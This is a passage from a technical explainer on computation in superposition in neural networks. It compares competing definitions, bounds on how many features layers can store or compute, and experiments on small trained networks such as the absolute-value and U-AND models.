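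The replies to the post offered several reasons why a useless XOR might be readable:

- One commenter proposed interference. If the model computes A slightly differently when B is on, for instance because both rely on the same attention heads, a probe can pick up the systematic difference.
- Another suggested that early layers compute many functions speculatively, because they can't tell what later layers will need. This predicts that the XORs would disappear from a model trained to be sparse.
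- Shah thought that some XORs are useful after all, since an XOR with "contains 'not'" is what one would compute to handle negation, and that the others are incidental.

Marks favored a fourth explanation, in which a probe combines many useful features the model computes that happen to correlate slightly with the AND of A and B. One attempt to replicate the result on a different model, using product reviews, found a weaker effect. Probes for the two original features were over 90% accurate, but those for their XOR reached at most 75%.

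Hänni and colleagues suggest that their random-layer theorem could explain the finding, because a layer that represents every AND alongside its inputs also represents every XOR. Marks repeated his experiment after shuffling the model's weights, which destroys what the model learned but keeps the weights' overall statistics, and concluded that chance was not the explanation. If random layers were enough, the shuffled model should have done well too. This counts against the suggestion but doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees only that a read-off exists. Marks had to find one from 2,400 examples in 5,120 dimensions. His features were also dense, each on in about half of the statements, while the theorem assumes sparse ones.

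The theorem does support Hänni and colleagues' more general warning that neither an accurate probe nor a direction that accounts for, say, 80% of a concept's variance is strong evidence that a model uses the concept. They extend the warning to sparse autoencoders, which search a model's activations for feature directions, because some of the directions found may play no part in what the model does next.

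Testing whether a model uses a feature requires an intervention. A commenter on Marks's post suggested deleting the XOR directions and checking whether the model gets worse at learning from examples in its prompt. Another proposed disabling the neurons and attention heads that matter most for one of the original features and checking whether the XOR survives, but was unsure how to interpret either outcome, because this might remove too much or too little.

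The right description of a layer also depends on how the next layer uses it. In the example with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, each neuron can be described as a detector for "at least two of these 500 inputs", which requires listing about 5 million connections. The layer can also be described by its ANDs, which requires 50 million read-offs with about 25 neurons each. If the next layer just adds up a few neurons, the neuron description is shorter and more accurate, and the ANDs are a by-product. If each of 10,000 neurons in the next layer reads the AND of a different pair, the network uses only those 10,000 ANDs, though a probe could read the other 49.99 million.

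## Rival definitions of computing in superposition

A read-off standard determines whether one AND is available from a layer, but not whether the layer's inputs must be packed into fewer dimensions than there are features, whether its outputs must be, or what to compare with the number of neurons. Researchers have made these choices in at least six ways, so the same small network can meet one definition and fail another. Three networks make good test cases: the storage autoencoder with 80 features in 20 dimensions, the absolute-value model with 100 features and 40 neurons, and U-AND with plain inputs, where each feature has its own coordinate.

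### A small layer between two large ones

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that networks can "perform computation entirely in superposition rather than just using it as storage". On this reading, a network computes in superposition if a hidden layer with fewer neurons than features computes a nonlinear function of those features. In Elhage and colleagues' experiment, only the hidden layer is small. The wide input and output stand for the much larger, sparser network that they suspected a trained network noisily simulates.

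Read literally, this definition also covers the naive solution, in which 40 neurons compute 20 absolute values exactly and ignore the other 80 features, since that too is a small layer between two large ones. The definition should therefore also require the network to succeed on more features than the naive solution does. The word "entirely" is also a stretch, since the features enter and leave as separate numbers. Hänni and colleagues cite the 2022 work as a model that involves "almost no computation". That slightly understates the computation, because the absolute value does need the ReLU, even though the task never combines two features.

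### Superposition that helps

Hänni and colleagues use the term computation in superposition for cases where "superposition is actively helpful for efficiently accomplishing the task", and contrast it with representational superposition. They study it because they guess that if training gives networks an incentive to learn as many circuits as possible, the networks will probably compute those circuits in the most compressed way they can.

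Without the contrast, the quoted phrase would include the storage autoencoder, since superposition helps that network do its task. "Helpful" also has to be defined by a baseline and a resource to count. Hänni and colleagues compare against the naive solution and count neurons, and by that measure the advantage for U-AND looks very large. In the example with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 shared neurons replace about 50 million.

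Elhage and colleagues had already pointed out that the number of neurons may be the wrong thing to minimise. The main constraint is the number of arithmetic operations, and some architectures skip the operations for inactive neurons. Mixture-of-experts models, for instance, run only some blocks of neurons on each input. If a network performed operations only for neurons that fire, superposition would probably not be worthwhile. In the U-AND example with three inputs on, three ANDs are true, so three neurons of the naive solution fire. In the shared layer, a neuron fires if it connects to at least two of the three active inputs, and about 70 of the 10,000 do. The shared layer has 1/5,000 as many neurons as the naive solution, but more than 20 times as many fire.

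The task's inputs can also be plain, with one dimension per feature, or packed, with features sharing dimensions. *Toward a Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) starts with plain inputs and then moves to packed ones. With packed inputs, each neuron's weight vector is the sum of the directions of the features it should respond to. Two random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so when about d features feed one neuron, a single unrelated feature can shift its weighted sum by about 1 and make it fire by mistake. Each feature connects to a given neuron with probability about 1/√d, so neurons start to misfire at about d^1.5 features in total (ignoring logarithmic factors).

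For 10,000 dimensions that is about a million features. But a layer that takes the AND of every pair of 10,000 plain features produces 50 million features, so the next layer can't repeat the task. Vaintrob and colleagues therefore replace "every pair" with a chosen list of pairs. They write that "nowhere in the construction are there as many dimensions as features", so their circuit fits the word "entirely" much better than the 2022 model does.

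### Inputs, neurons and outputs all packed

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, make packing part of the definition. With n neurons and m input features, "a model is said to compute in superposition if n < m", and both the inputs and the outputs must be packed. They think of a network as a chain of logical steps, each of which turns one set of active features into another, so every step must output its results in a form the next step can use. Their construction does this without error, since errors would otherwise build up along the chain.

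Adler and Shavit object that Vaintrob and colleagues put only the neurons in superposition, which avoids some of the main difficulties. They also note that the algorithm for that easier problem uses fewer neurons than their own lower bound allows. The two results are compatible because Adler and Shavit's bound is on parameters, and it becomes a bound on neurons only if every weight matrix is n by n. The matrices are much larger when the inputs and outputs are not in superposition. Reading 50 million ANDs from 10,000 neurons, with 25 neurons per AND, takes 1.25 billion nonzero weights, more than ten times as many as a square matrix of that width can hold.

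The complaint applies only to the basic version of the task, because Vaintrob and colleagues later put the inputs in superposition too. They also don't suppose that a real network would write out all the ANDs in a layer with one coordinate for each. A later component would read the ones it needs directly from the neurons, and in that sense the outputs are already in superposition.

A more serious problem is that the inequality n < m compares neurons with inputs and ignores how many functions the network computes. The layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons fails it, although it provides 50 million ANDs. Adler and Shavit also study a task they call Neural Permutation, which puts m yes/no features into a new order. This task can satisfy the inequality, although every output is a copy of an input. They include it on purpose, and their lower bound on neurons is the same for permutations as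 for ANDs. This suggests that many of the neurons needed to work with packed features are used to send each feature to the right place without error. Their introduction also gives a looser definition, in which any network with more features than neurons computes in superposition. That definition would include networks that only store features.

### Counting functions

Bhagat and colleagues ask whether models can "implement more nonlinear functions than they have nonlinearities when inputs are sparse". Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use nearly the same words but compare the number of functions with the number of neurons in one place and the number of dimensions in another. Whether the absolute-value model computes in superposition depends on what one counts. It has 40 hidden neurons for 100 functions, but 140 ReLUs if the output layer is included.

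Counting the functions a layer computes is difficult because some can be derived from others. A layer that passes on two yes/no features and their AND also makes their OR and XOR linearly readable, so one nonlinearity produces three nonlinear functions exactly, even on dense inputs. A simple fix is to exclude any function that is a weighted sum of the inputs and the functions already counted. Under that rule, N neurons with exact linear readouts can provide at most N functions. Providing more requires approximation, so the definition must include a tolerance for error.

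Telling whether a trained network computes all the functions also takes some care. The natural test is whether it beats the naive loss. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues published a network that passed this test and seemed to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. It stores the input features along random, nearly perpendicular directions and adds the stored input to its output. Bhagat and colleagues showed that, because these directions overlap slightly, the network was learning the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small overlaps between features. The 50 neurons could lower the loss by fitting part of Mx. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the naive loss disappeared on sparse inputs. Making M larger increased the advantage up to a point, and a network trained with M returned to the naive loss as soon as training continued without M.

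Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore left out M and changed the error measure instead. Under squared error, half the features had almost no error and the other half had nearly all of it. With every higher power they tried, from 2.5 to 8, the error was almost the same for all 100 features (standard deviation below 5% of the mean). The naive solution's fourth-power loss is about 28 times that of their trained network. Similar error across features would be weak evidence by itself, since Braun's network also responded to all 100 alike, at around 70% of the correct strength. But that network's shortcut isn't available without M.

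Their network still computes none of its functions exactly. An active feature's output has a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, because shrinking every output also shrinks the false signals in the other 99. For an input of 1, the output is therefore off by about 0.19. Whether the network meets the definition depends on how accurate an output must be, which the definition doesn't specify. If it must be within 0.1 of the correct value, the network computes none of its 100 functions and the naive solution computes 50. If a rough answer is enough, the network computes all 100.

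The training loss also affects what a later layer could read. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* trained 400 small networks and calculated how many features can be active before some feature cannot be reliably detected by any weighted sum plus a constant. After training with squared error, detection failed with just one active feature. After training with fourth-power error, it worked with up to about ten in the widest networks, which had 400 neurons. These limits assume the worst-case strengths for the active features, so typical inputs are easier.

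The function count also doesn't account for how the inputs are represented. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main network receives uncompressed inputs, but they also trained a version that compresses the 100 features into 50 dimensions before they reach the 50 neurons. Its errors were less even, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean instead of 3%. This suggests a weaker kind of superposition, though they measured only this spread and didn't check the mechanism.

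### Many small networks inside one

In 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel proposed a more general picture in which one network runs many small networks at once. Their error calculations for networks with several layers were wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) gives a corrected construction. By its definition, a network computes in superposition if it carries out more computations on packed features than it has neurons, and does so "across multiple layers".

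There are T small networks, or circuits, each with d neurons per layer. The large network has D neurons per layer, more than d but fewer than the Td needed to give every circuit its own neurons. At most z circuits are active on any input. Each circuit neuron is spread over several neurons of the large network, and any two circuit neurons share at most one of them.

The words "across multiple layers" are there because the largest errors don't appear until the second layer:

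1. The designer can choose how the inputs enter the network, so each circuit's inputs arrive exactly where they should and the first layer starts without error.
2. In the first layer, active circuits share neurons with inactive ones, so some of their signal leaks into circuits that should be silent. The typical size of the leak is about √(zd/D).
3. In the second layer, the weights of the inactive circuits act on the leaked signal and send it back into the active circuits as noise. Switching a circuit off doesn't remove its weights, so the noise depends on all T circuits. Its typical size is about √(zT) · d/D.

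With 10,000 neurons per layer, 5,000 circuits of 10 neurons each and five circuits active, the leak in the first layer is about 0.07 and the noise in the second is about 0.16 (leaving out constants). From then on, the noise grows with the square root of the number of layers if something suppresses it, and otherwise by a factor of about 2.2 per layer, reaching 0.8 by the fourth layer. To suppress the noise, the construction relies on the flat part of the ReLU, which keeps a neuron at zero if it serves only inactive circuits. This works only if small disturbances don't affect inactive circuits, which the construction assumes.

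Under this definition, no network with a single computing layer qualifies. A footnote in the post raises this objection to an earlier text with a section called "Computation in Superposition", evidently the 2022 paper. But another footnote recommends adding noise to the inputs of a one-layer model to imitate a later layer, which weakens the case for requiring depth. Linda Linsefors, one of the post's authors, tried this and found that her one-layer networks learned to give each circuit only a few neurons when the inputs were noisy, but not when they were clean. She calls the evidence very preliminary. If the result holds up, the condition that matters is noisy input, which depth usually provides.

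Whether a network performs more computations than it has neurons also depends on how the circuits are written, as *Circuits in Superposition 2* acknowledges. Two ReLU neurons can form a unit that is flat at both ends, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), and a circuit may need fewer of these units than plain ReLUs. The total Td would then change even though the circuits do the same work. Linsefors also wouldn't count a network that places two circuits on top of each other in the same neurons, as networks trained with squared error readily do.

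### One operation on a whole sum

Researchers in a different field, called vector symbolic architectures or hyperdimensional computing, had used the idea for decades by then. A programmer represents each symbol by a random vector with, for example, 10,000 coordinates of +1 or −1, and combines symbols with a few fixed operations, mainly addition, coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication (written *) and shuffling the order of the coordinates. Kanerva (2026), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, describes this as computing in superposition.

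To store the facts x = a and y = b, one can form the vector S = X\*A + Y\*B. Every coordinate of X\*X is 1, so multiplying S by X gives

X\*S = A + X\*Y\*B.

The first term is the value of x, and the second looks like random noise. The result's dot product with A, divided by 10,000, is 1, give or take 0.01, while its dot product with an unrelated vector, scaled the same way, is 0, give or take 0.014. The multiplication acted on both stored facts at once because it distributes over the sum. Kanerva describes an experiment in which this kind of arithmetic was enough to identify languages. For each of 21 European languages, the program built a vector for every three-letter sequence in about a million bytes of text and added the vectors into one profile. It then matched each of 21,000 test sentences to the most similar profile and got 97.3% right. With 27 symbols there are 19,683 possible sequences,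 about twice the number of coordinates, and a single dot product compares all their counts at once, with some noise.

This usage doesn't require computing more functions than there are units. Multiplying the sum by a fixed vector is a linear operation, so it is no harder than doubling two features that share a dimension. The features are known from the start because the programmer chooses their vectors. Kanerva calls this "fundamentally different" from the way an autoencoder or a deep network arrives at its representations.

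Multiplying a sum by itself, however, can compute ANDs. If s features are on, squaring each coordinate of the plain sum of their vectors X_k gives s plus twice the sum of the products X_k\*X_ℓ over all active pairs. Each pair has its own nearly perpendicular direction, so a read-off along X_k\*X_ℓ gives the AND of features k and ℓ. With 10,000 coordinates and ten features on, the typical error is about 0.08. For 20,000 features, already packed into those coordinates, the squares make 200 million ANDs readable, although the worst readings will be much less accurate than the typical one. Vaintrob and colleagues also found that, in their constructions, neurons that square their input can handle far more features than ReLUs, and they list the gap as an open problem. So the older usage doesn't require computation in the sense of Hänni and colleagues, but its operations can carry it out.

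### The definitions side by side

| Definition | What must be packed | Error allowed | What is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | The hidden layer | Small average squared error | Features against hidden neurons |
| Hänni and colleagues | The hidden layer, and the inputs in the stronger version | Below ε on every allowed input | Neurons against those of the naive solution |
| Adler and Shavit | Inputs, neurons and outputs | None in their construction | Neurons against input features |
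| Bhagat and colleagues; Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | The hidden layer | Depends on the loss | Nonlinear functions against nonlinearities or neurons |
| *Circuits in Superposition 2* | Every layer | Noise smaller than the signal in each circuit | Neurons of all circuits against neurons of the network |
| Kanerva | The data, as sums of vectors | Small enough to recognise the right vector | Nothing |

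Not all of the verdicts below come from the researchers themselves. Some follow from applying their wording to networks that they don't discuss.

| Definition | Storage autoencoder | Absolute-value model | U-AND, plain inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hänni and colleagues | No | Barely | Yes |
| Adler and Shavit | No | No | No |
| Bhagat and colleagues; Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | No | Yes, if only hidden neurons count | Yes |
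| *Circuits in Superposition 2* | No | No | No |
| Kanerva | Only as an encoding | No | No |

Everyone agrees that the autoencoder only stores features, except under Adler and Shavit's looser wording. Nobody disputes that U-AND computes many ANDs with few neurons, but there is disagreement over whether its plain inputs and single layer disqualify it. Kanerva's usage excludes U-AND for a different reason, which is that a ReLU doesn't distribute over the sum of feature vectors that forms the weighted inputs to its neurons.

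### Bottlenecks and neurons

Neel Nanda instead distinguishes two kinds of superposition by where they occur. Bottleneck superposition occurs when a network passes more features through a linear space than the space has dimensions. This can happen in a word embedding or in the residual stream, the vector that the layers of a language model read from and add to. Neuron superposition occurs when a layer with a nonlinear activation function holds more features than it has neurons.

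The location of superposition only partly determines whether it involves computation. Bottleneck superposition is always storage, because a linear layer cannot compute new nonlinear features. Neuron superposition may or may not involve computation. In the 2022 copying experiment, training raised the biases until the hidden ReLUs acted linearly, and such a layer can hold more features than it has neurons without having computed any of them.

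Newgas draws another distinction, using "computation in superposition" for computing on features that are already in superposition and "compressed computation" for computing with too few neurons. In those terms, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's main network does only compressed computation, since its input features are not in superposition. Their paper's title describes compressed computation under a fourth-power loss as "likely Computation in Superposition", which makes sense only under the definition that counts functions.

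### Storage without computation, and computation without storage

Packed inputs and a surplus of new features can occur separately, and each of the four combinations has a simple example.

| | No more new features than neurons | More new features than neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inputs | One neuron, ReLU(x + y − 1), for each AND | 10,000 shared neurons that serve 50 million ANDs |
| Packed inputs | Three features at 120° and one neuron for the AND of two of them | 20,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, with each coordinate squared |

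The bottom left cell shows computation on features in superposition, but not computational superposition. A neuron with a lowered threshold computes the AND of two of the three packed features, as long as all three aren't on together. But the layer uses one neuron for one AND, so it saves no neurons. Every layer of a network could take packed features as input in this way and never compute more new features than it has neurons.

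Computational superposition doesn't require representational superposition in a layer's input, but it does require it in the output. If a later layer can read more new features than there are neurons, each with its own weighted sum, then the neurons must represent more features than they have dimensions. The AND, OR and XOR from a single neuron are an exception only if one counts features that are weighted sums of others. Representational superposition doesn't imply computational superposition, because a layer can pass on thousands of features in superposition without computing any new ones.

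## How many features can be stored and how many computed

Adler and Shavit claim that a layer can represent exponentially more features than it can compute. By their account, representing m′ features can take as few as about log m′ neurons, while computing them in superposition takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). Leaving out constants and taking logarithms to base 2, these bounds are about 20 neurons to represent a million features and 4,500 to compute them. For a trillion features, they are about 40 and 6.3 million.

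The figure of 20 dimensions is a best case, because it relies on a binary code that works only if one feature is on at a time. If two features can be on and each must be read off linearly to within 1/2, the earlier estimate for random directions gives about 880 dimensions. The growth is still logarithmic, so squaring the number of features only doubles the number of dimensions.

### Counting the functions

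The lower bound comes from the number of different functions that one architecture must be able to compute. Suppose a network receives m yes/no features, at most two of which are on, and must output the ANDs of m′ chosen pairs in a given order. Only the network's parameters, not its architecture, change with the list of pairs.

1. The network's output depends only on its parameters and its input. If two lists had the same parameters, the network would give the same outputs for both.
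2. Any two different lists need different outputs on some input. If they differ in, say, the fifth place, switching on just the two features that the first list has there makes the fifth output 1 for the first list and 0 for the second. So every list needs its own parameters.
3. A million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so each place in a list can hold any of about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and naming one takes 39 bits. A list of a million ANDs therefore needs about 39 million bits. In general there must be at least m′ pairs to choose from, so the total is at least on the order of m′ log m′.
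4. A matrix that joins n neurons to n others has n² weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, the number of bits is proportional to n², so n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′).

The constants depend on how the bit count is converted into a number of neurons. If all 39 million bits are stored in one square matrix, the layer needs about 6,200 neurons with one-bit weights and about 1,600 with 16-bit weights.

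In the first three steps, Adler and Shavit let the output be any function of the parameters and the input, so the bound on bits holds for every activation function and for both packed and plain inputs. Only the fourth step assumes square matrices.

Some lists have much shorter descriptions. For example, "take the AND of each feature with the next one" describes a million ANDs. Such lists are rare, since fewer than one in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full 39 million bits. The bound therefore applies to arbitrary lists, and a network whose features combine in some regular way could use fewer parameters.

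The bound also depends on the order of the outputs. Of the 39 million bits, about 20 million specify which pairs are on the list, and the other 18.5 million or so specify which output goes where. Adler and Shavit prove a weaker bound for networks that may give their outputs in any order, which they list as a limitation of their result. Specifying how to reorder a million features, without computing anything, also takes about 18.5 million bits, which explains why their bounds for permutations and ANDs have the same form.

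### Allowing errors

Small errors in the outputs don't weaken the bound. If every output is within 1/2 of the correct 0 or 1, rounding gives the exact answer, and the argument already allows any processing of the outputs. Allowing random errors doesn't weaken it either. If a network is wrong with a fixed probability below 1/2 on each input, running it several times and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error.

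Permanent errors on some inputs do make a difference, because if two functions differ on a single input, one set of parameters can serve both with only one mistake. Adler and Shavit therefore keep only functions that differ from each other on many inputs. If the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, two functions that disagree on more than a fraction 2ε still need different parameter values. Similarly, the codewords of an error-correcting code must differ in enough symbols to remain distinguishable after a few errors.

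The effect of allowing errors is easy to calculate for permutations of m features, tested with one feature on at a time. At most m!/(m − k)! permutations differ from a given one in k places or fewer, so there is a set of at least (m − k)! permutations, any two of which differ in more than k places. With a million features and errors on 10% of inputs, k is 200,000. The bound then falls from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million, and the minimum number of neurons falls by only about a tenth.

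For ANDs the bound is still of order m′ log m′, but when errors are allowed it can only hold over a set of inputs on which the chosen ANDs are often true. With a million features and a million chosen ANDs, for example, only two in every million pairs are chosen. A network that always outputs 0 is then right on 99.9998% of the inputs with exactly two features on, and it needs no parameters.

### Why U-AND escapes the bound

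A layer whose width grows only as a power of log m can compute the AND of every pair among m features on plain inputs. This appears to violate the bound, which would require the number of neurons to grow roughly in proportion to m, since there are about m²/2 ANDs.

But U-AND always computes every pairwise AND, so the parameters don't need to encode a choice of pairs, and random weights are enough. Reading particular ANDs from the layer does require a choice, but the theorem doesn't count the weights that do the reading. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons made all the pairwise ANDs of a million features readable, and the next layer also had 1,000 neurons. The matrix between them would have a million weights, or 16 million bits at 16 bits each. Specifying an arbitrary ordered list of a million ANDs takes 39 million bits, so the matrix would be too small to pick one out.

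The plain outputs also help, because they allow a read-off matrix far larger than n by n, but the plain inputs matter less. The dense random layer of Hänni and colleagues handles packed inputs even when m is any fixed power of the width, as long as the number of active features is fixed. A layer of 10,000 neurons could in principle receive 100 million packed features and make about 5 × 10¹⁵ ANDs available to read off. This is consistent with the counting bound, because the function is still fixed and the read-offs are still free.

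### Two ways to chain packed layers

Each step of a deep network has to take in features in superposition, compute specific new ones, and output those in superposition for the next step. Hänni and colleagues' construction lets a network of width d run circuits with about d^1.5 features per step. Adler and Shavit's construction computes m′ features with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, so n neurons can compute nearly n² features.

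The limit of about d^1.5 features for d neurons comes from the layers that clean up errors. Ignoring the dependence on the number of active features, each of the m features connects to about √d neurons in these layers, so each neuron sums about m/√d readings with random signs. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, each neuron sums about 10,000 readings. If each reading is off by about 1/√d, or 0.01, the sum is off by about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The neurons then round their sums to the nearest whole number, which works only if the error is below 1/3. A million is 10,000^1.5, so the construction stops working at around d^1.5 features.

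Adler and Shavit use much sparser codes, in which each feature occupies only about log m neurons. If a million features share 50,000 neurons and each feature uses 20 of them, each neuron is shared by 400 features. To read a feature, the network averages its 20 neurons. When one feature is on, the chance that another shares a neuron with it is about 0.8%, so only about three of the 400 features on any neuron have a false reading, typically of 1/20 each. These readings add up to about 0.16 on average. Thresholding removes this noise, so the next step starts from the exact code of the correct features. In general, the noise is proportional to m log² m/n², so it stays small as long as n is somewhat larger than √m · log m.

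Reading a million features one by one would take a million units, but this is unnecessary because the matrices that read the packed features, rearrange them and pack the result can be multiplied together in advance into a single n-by-n matrix. For ANDs, the rearranging matrix gives both features of a pair the same code, so that each neuron in the code computes the AND in the standard way. This works well for features that appear in few ANDs, at most about 31 when there are a million ANDs in total. For features that appear in more, Adler and Shavit give each input its own reusable code, as in the U-AND construction. They need a third method for pairs that combine the two kinds of feature.

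### Linear and thresholded interfaces

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (May 2026, since revised) traces the two capacities to what each construction passes between layers. It first extends the Welch–Rankin bound to any choice of linear read-offs. If F features share d dimensions, with F much larger than d, and an active feature reads 1, the largest false reading a single active feature can cause is at least about 1/√d.

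Hänni and colleagues keep every feature linearly readable, with a small error, at every step. Their error-correcting layer tolerates an incoming error of up to about d^(1/4)/F^(1/2). Setting this equal to the unavoidable error of 1/√d gives a limit of F = d^1.5. Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage, so each reading only has to fall on the correct side of a cutoff, and the limit on small linear errors no longer applies.

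A test with random directions shows how much the two standards differ. With 65,536 (256²) features in 256 dimensions and two features on, a threshold of 1/2 on each reading recovered the state of every feature in at least 95% of trials, while the readings had a typical error of 0.088. A threshold of 0.6 worked with up to four features on. These numbers of active features are small, but in theory they should grow roughly as d/log d, where d is the number of dimensions.

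Hänni and colleagues' error-correcting neurons round their sums too, but the two proofs differ in how the errors are distributed before the rounding. In the example with 50,000 neurons, one active feature produces false readings of 1/20 on 0.8% of the million features, and the squares of these errors add up to 20. Dense random directions would produce errors of about 1/√50,000 on all million features, with the same total. The limit on linear reading fixes this total, whichever code the layer uses. Sparse codes concentrate it in a few larger errors and leave most readings exactly right. A guarantee that every reading is within ε doesn't capture this, because it has to allow for all the readings being off at once.

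*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* describes d^1.5 as specific to one template rather than an impossibility result. At realistic widths it may not even be the smaller figure:

| Features per step | 10,000 neurons | 1 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues' construction | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Adler and Shavit's construction | 300,000 | 1.1 billion |
| Adler and Shavit's upper limit | 4.5 million | 29 billion |

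The table omits constants and, in its first row, logarithmic factors that Hänni and colleagues don't specify, so it can't be used to rank the constructions. It does show that "nearly n²" can be far below n² in a layer of ordinary size.

The required width also depends on how many features are active at once. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, the width grows with the square of this number, so ten active features multiply the width by 100. Adler and Shavit's basic construction assumes at most two active features, and extending it to v multiplies the width by about v · 2^v · log m. For v = 10 and m = one million features, that factor is about 200,000, which would make the layer far wider than the naive solution. Some limit on active features is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit note that without one, even a small reduction in the number of neurons in a single layer would refute the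 Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption about which problems have no fast algorithm.

### The two exponents for U-AND

Hänni and colleagues give two conflicting widths for U-AND on m packed input features. The abstract gives m^(2/3), while the theorem gives √m. The formal version in the appendix uses m for the number of ANDs and m_in for the number of inputs, but it still gives a width of √m_in, so the conflict remains.

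The sketched construction supports only the larger width. Its neurons start to misfire when a layer of d neurons holds about d^1.5 features, so m = 1,000,000 inputs need about 10,000 neurons, or m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. With only √m = 1,000 neurons, the noise in each neuron's sum is about 5.6, which would be too large for the neuron to compute any AND. The dense random layer still achieves the smaller width, so neither exponent is a minimum.

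The same m^(2/3) appears in their theorem on deep circuits, where m is the number of both input and output features at each step. Adler and Shavit use the exponent in this sense when they compare it with their own. This meaning of m doesn't apply to U-AND, which has about m²/2 outputs. Substituting that number for m would give a width of about m^(4/3), which is more neurons than inputs.

### Holding features and using them

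The exponential gap is between the number of neurons needed to store features and the number needed to use them. The storage figure leaves out the weights that write a million features into the layer and read them back. Leaving out the read-offs for computation too removes most of the gap, because the width needed for U-AND on plain inputs also grows only as a power of log m. Counting them in both cases makes the storage requirement large as well, since a next layer that sends each stored feature to an arbitrary place in its own code needs 18.5 million bits to specify the permutation.

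Computing is even harder when the outputs must be in superposition and accurate enough for another step of computation, because each step must remove the interference it adds. The squared-error bound for computing many ReLUs with few neurons is a separate limit, and it applies even to one fixed set of functions, for which the counting argument gives no bound.

These limits also affect how many features interpretability researchers should expect to find. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a network can store and compute with about d² features, where d is the layer's width, and suggest that sparse autoencoder dictionaries should grow at the same rate. For 4,096 dimensions that would be about 17 million directions, while the released dictionaries for that width in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* have about 65,000. That paper warns against using dictionary size to measure how much a network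 computes, because an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations.

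## Testing the definitions on small networks

The constructions in the previous section show what a layer can compute when someone chooses its weights. Training may not find such weights, and researchers have to infer what a trained network computes from its loss, weights and responses. They inferred incorrectly for the 50-neuron network of Dan Braun and colleagues, which outperformed the naive solution because its target included the mixing term Mx.

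### A low loss for the wrong reason

Braun and colleagues built the network to test methods that split a trained network's weights into separate mechanisms. It has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, and the target output for each input x is x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix W_E maps each input to its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the network reads its outputs along the same directions.

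The stored input should supply x, and the neurons should supply the 100 ReLUs, of which the naive solution computes 50 at a loss of 0.0833 per active feature. But random directions in 1,000 dimensions have dot products of about 0.03, so reading one feature back also picks up about 3% of every other active feature. As Bhagat and colleagues showed, the neurons can lower the loss by correcting these errors, which makes their actual target

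ReLU(x) + Mx, with M = I − W_EᵀW_E.

Errors of 3% can lower the loss because a linear read-off has limited rank. When one feature is on with a positive value, the neurons have to reproduce a column of the matrix I + M, and 50 neurons can only reproduce a matrix of rank 50. If M is zero, this matrix is the identity, which is equally large in all 100 directions, so the neurons lose half of it whichever 50 directions they keep. With M, the matrix stretches some directions by a factor of up to about 1.5 and shrinks others to as little as 0.3. Neurons that keep the 50 most stretched directions leave a squared error of about 28, summed over the 100 features, instead of 50. If they output nothing for negative inputs, their loss is about 0.064. The naive solution, which ignores M, has a loss of about 0.117 on the same targets, so 0.064 should be compared with that figure rather than with 0.0833.

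This is a rough estimate for one active feature at a time, but it fits two of Bhagat and colleagues' measurements. The directions that the trained neurons read and write lie mostly in the space spanned by the 50 most stretched directions. The estimate also implies that M helps most when its entries have a typical size of 0.02 to 0.03, because larger entries add more error on negative inputs than they remove on positive ones. They found the turning point at about 0.03.

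When training continued without M, the loss returned to the naive level, so M did not help merely by steering training towards a good solution. Weights built by hand from M alone also beat the naive loss over a range of sizes of M, but not by as much as the trained weights did. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully reverse-engineer the trained network, which is presumably why their title includes "(probably)".

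### The same task with a clean target

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the fourth power of the error, after Lucius Bushnaq, one of the original network's designers, suggested changing the loss. Their network has no mixing term M, so M can't explain its advantage over the naive solution, a factor of about 28. Each feature is on 2% of the time, so an input has two active features on average.

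The weights show how 50 neurons serve all 100 features about equally well. The input weights fall into two clearly separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. The neurons with large weights for a feature form its codeword. Each codeword contains five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

Suppose only feature A is on, with value 1. Its codeword neurons each output about 0.34, and all the others receive −0.02 and output zero. If A is −1, its codeword neurons output zero and the others output 0.02. Each codeword neuron therefore computes the ReLU of A, and the read-off combines about five copies of it. About ten other features also use each of these neurons, so a single neuron's output can't identify A, but the whole codeword can because two codewords share only about 0.6 neurons on average.

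To check that the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim placed the hidden values that one feature produces on the codeword neurons of a second feature with a codeword of the same length. For every such pair, the largest output was the second feature's. So the output depends mostly on which neurons are active and little on the exact sizes of their activations.

Given the codewords, three numbers are enough to reproduce most of the network's performance. They are a weight for neurons in a codeword, a weight for neurons outside it, and a scale for the read-off. The read-off is the pseudoinverse of the input weights (the matrix that comes closest to undoing them), multiplied by this scale. The simplified network has 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. The exact codewords matter little if their overlaps are small. Hand-designed codes with five neurons per feature,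 ten features per neuron and small overlaps reach 1.12 times the trained loss, while codes with the same counts but unreduced overlaps reach 1.7 to 2.0 times.

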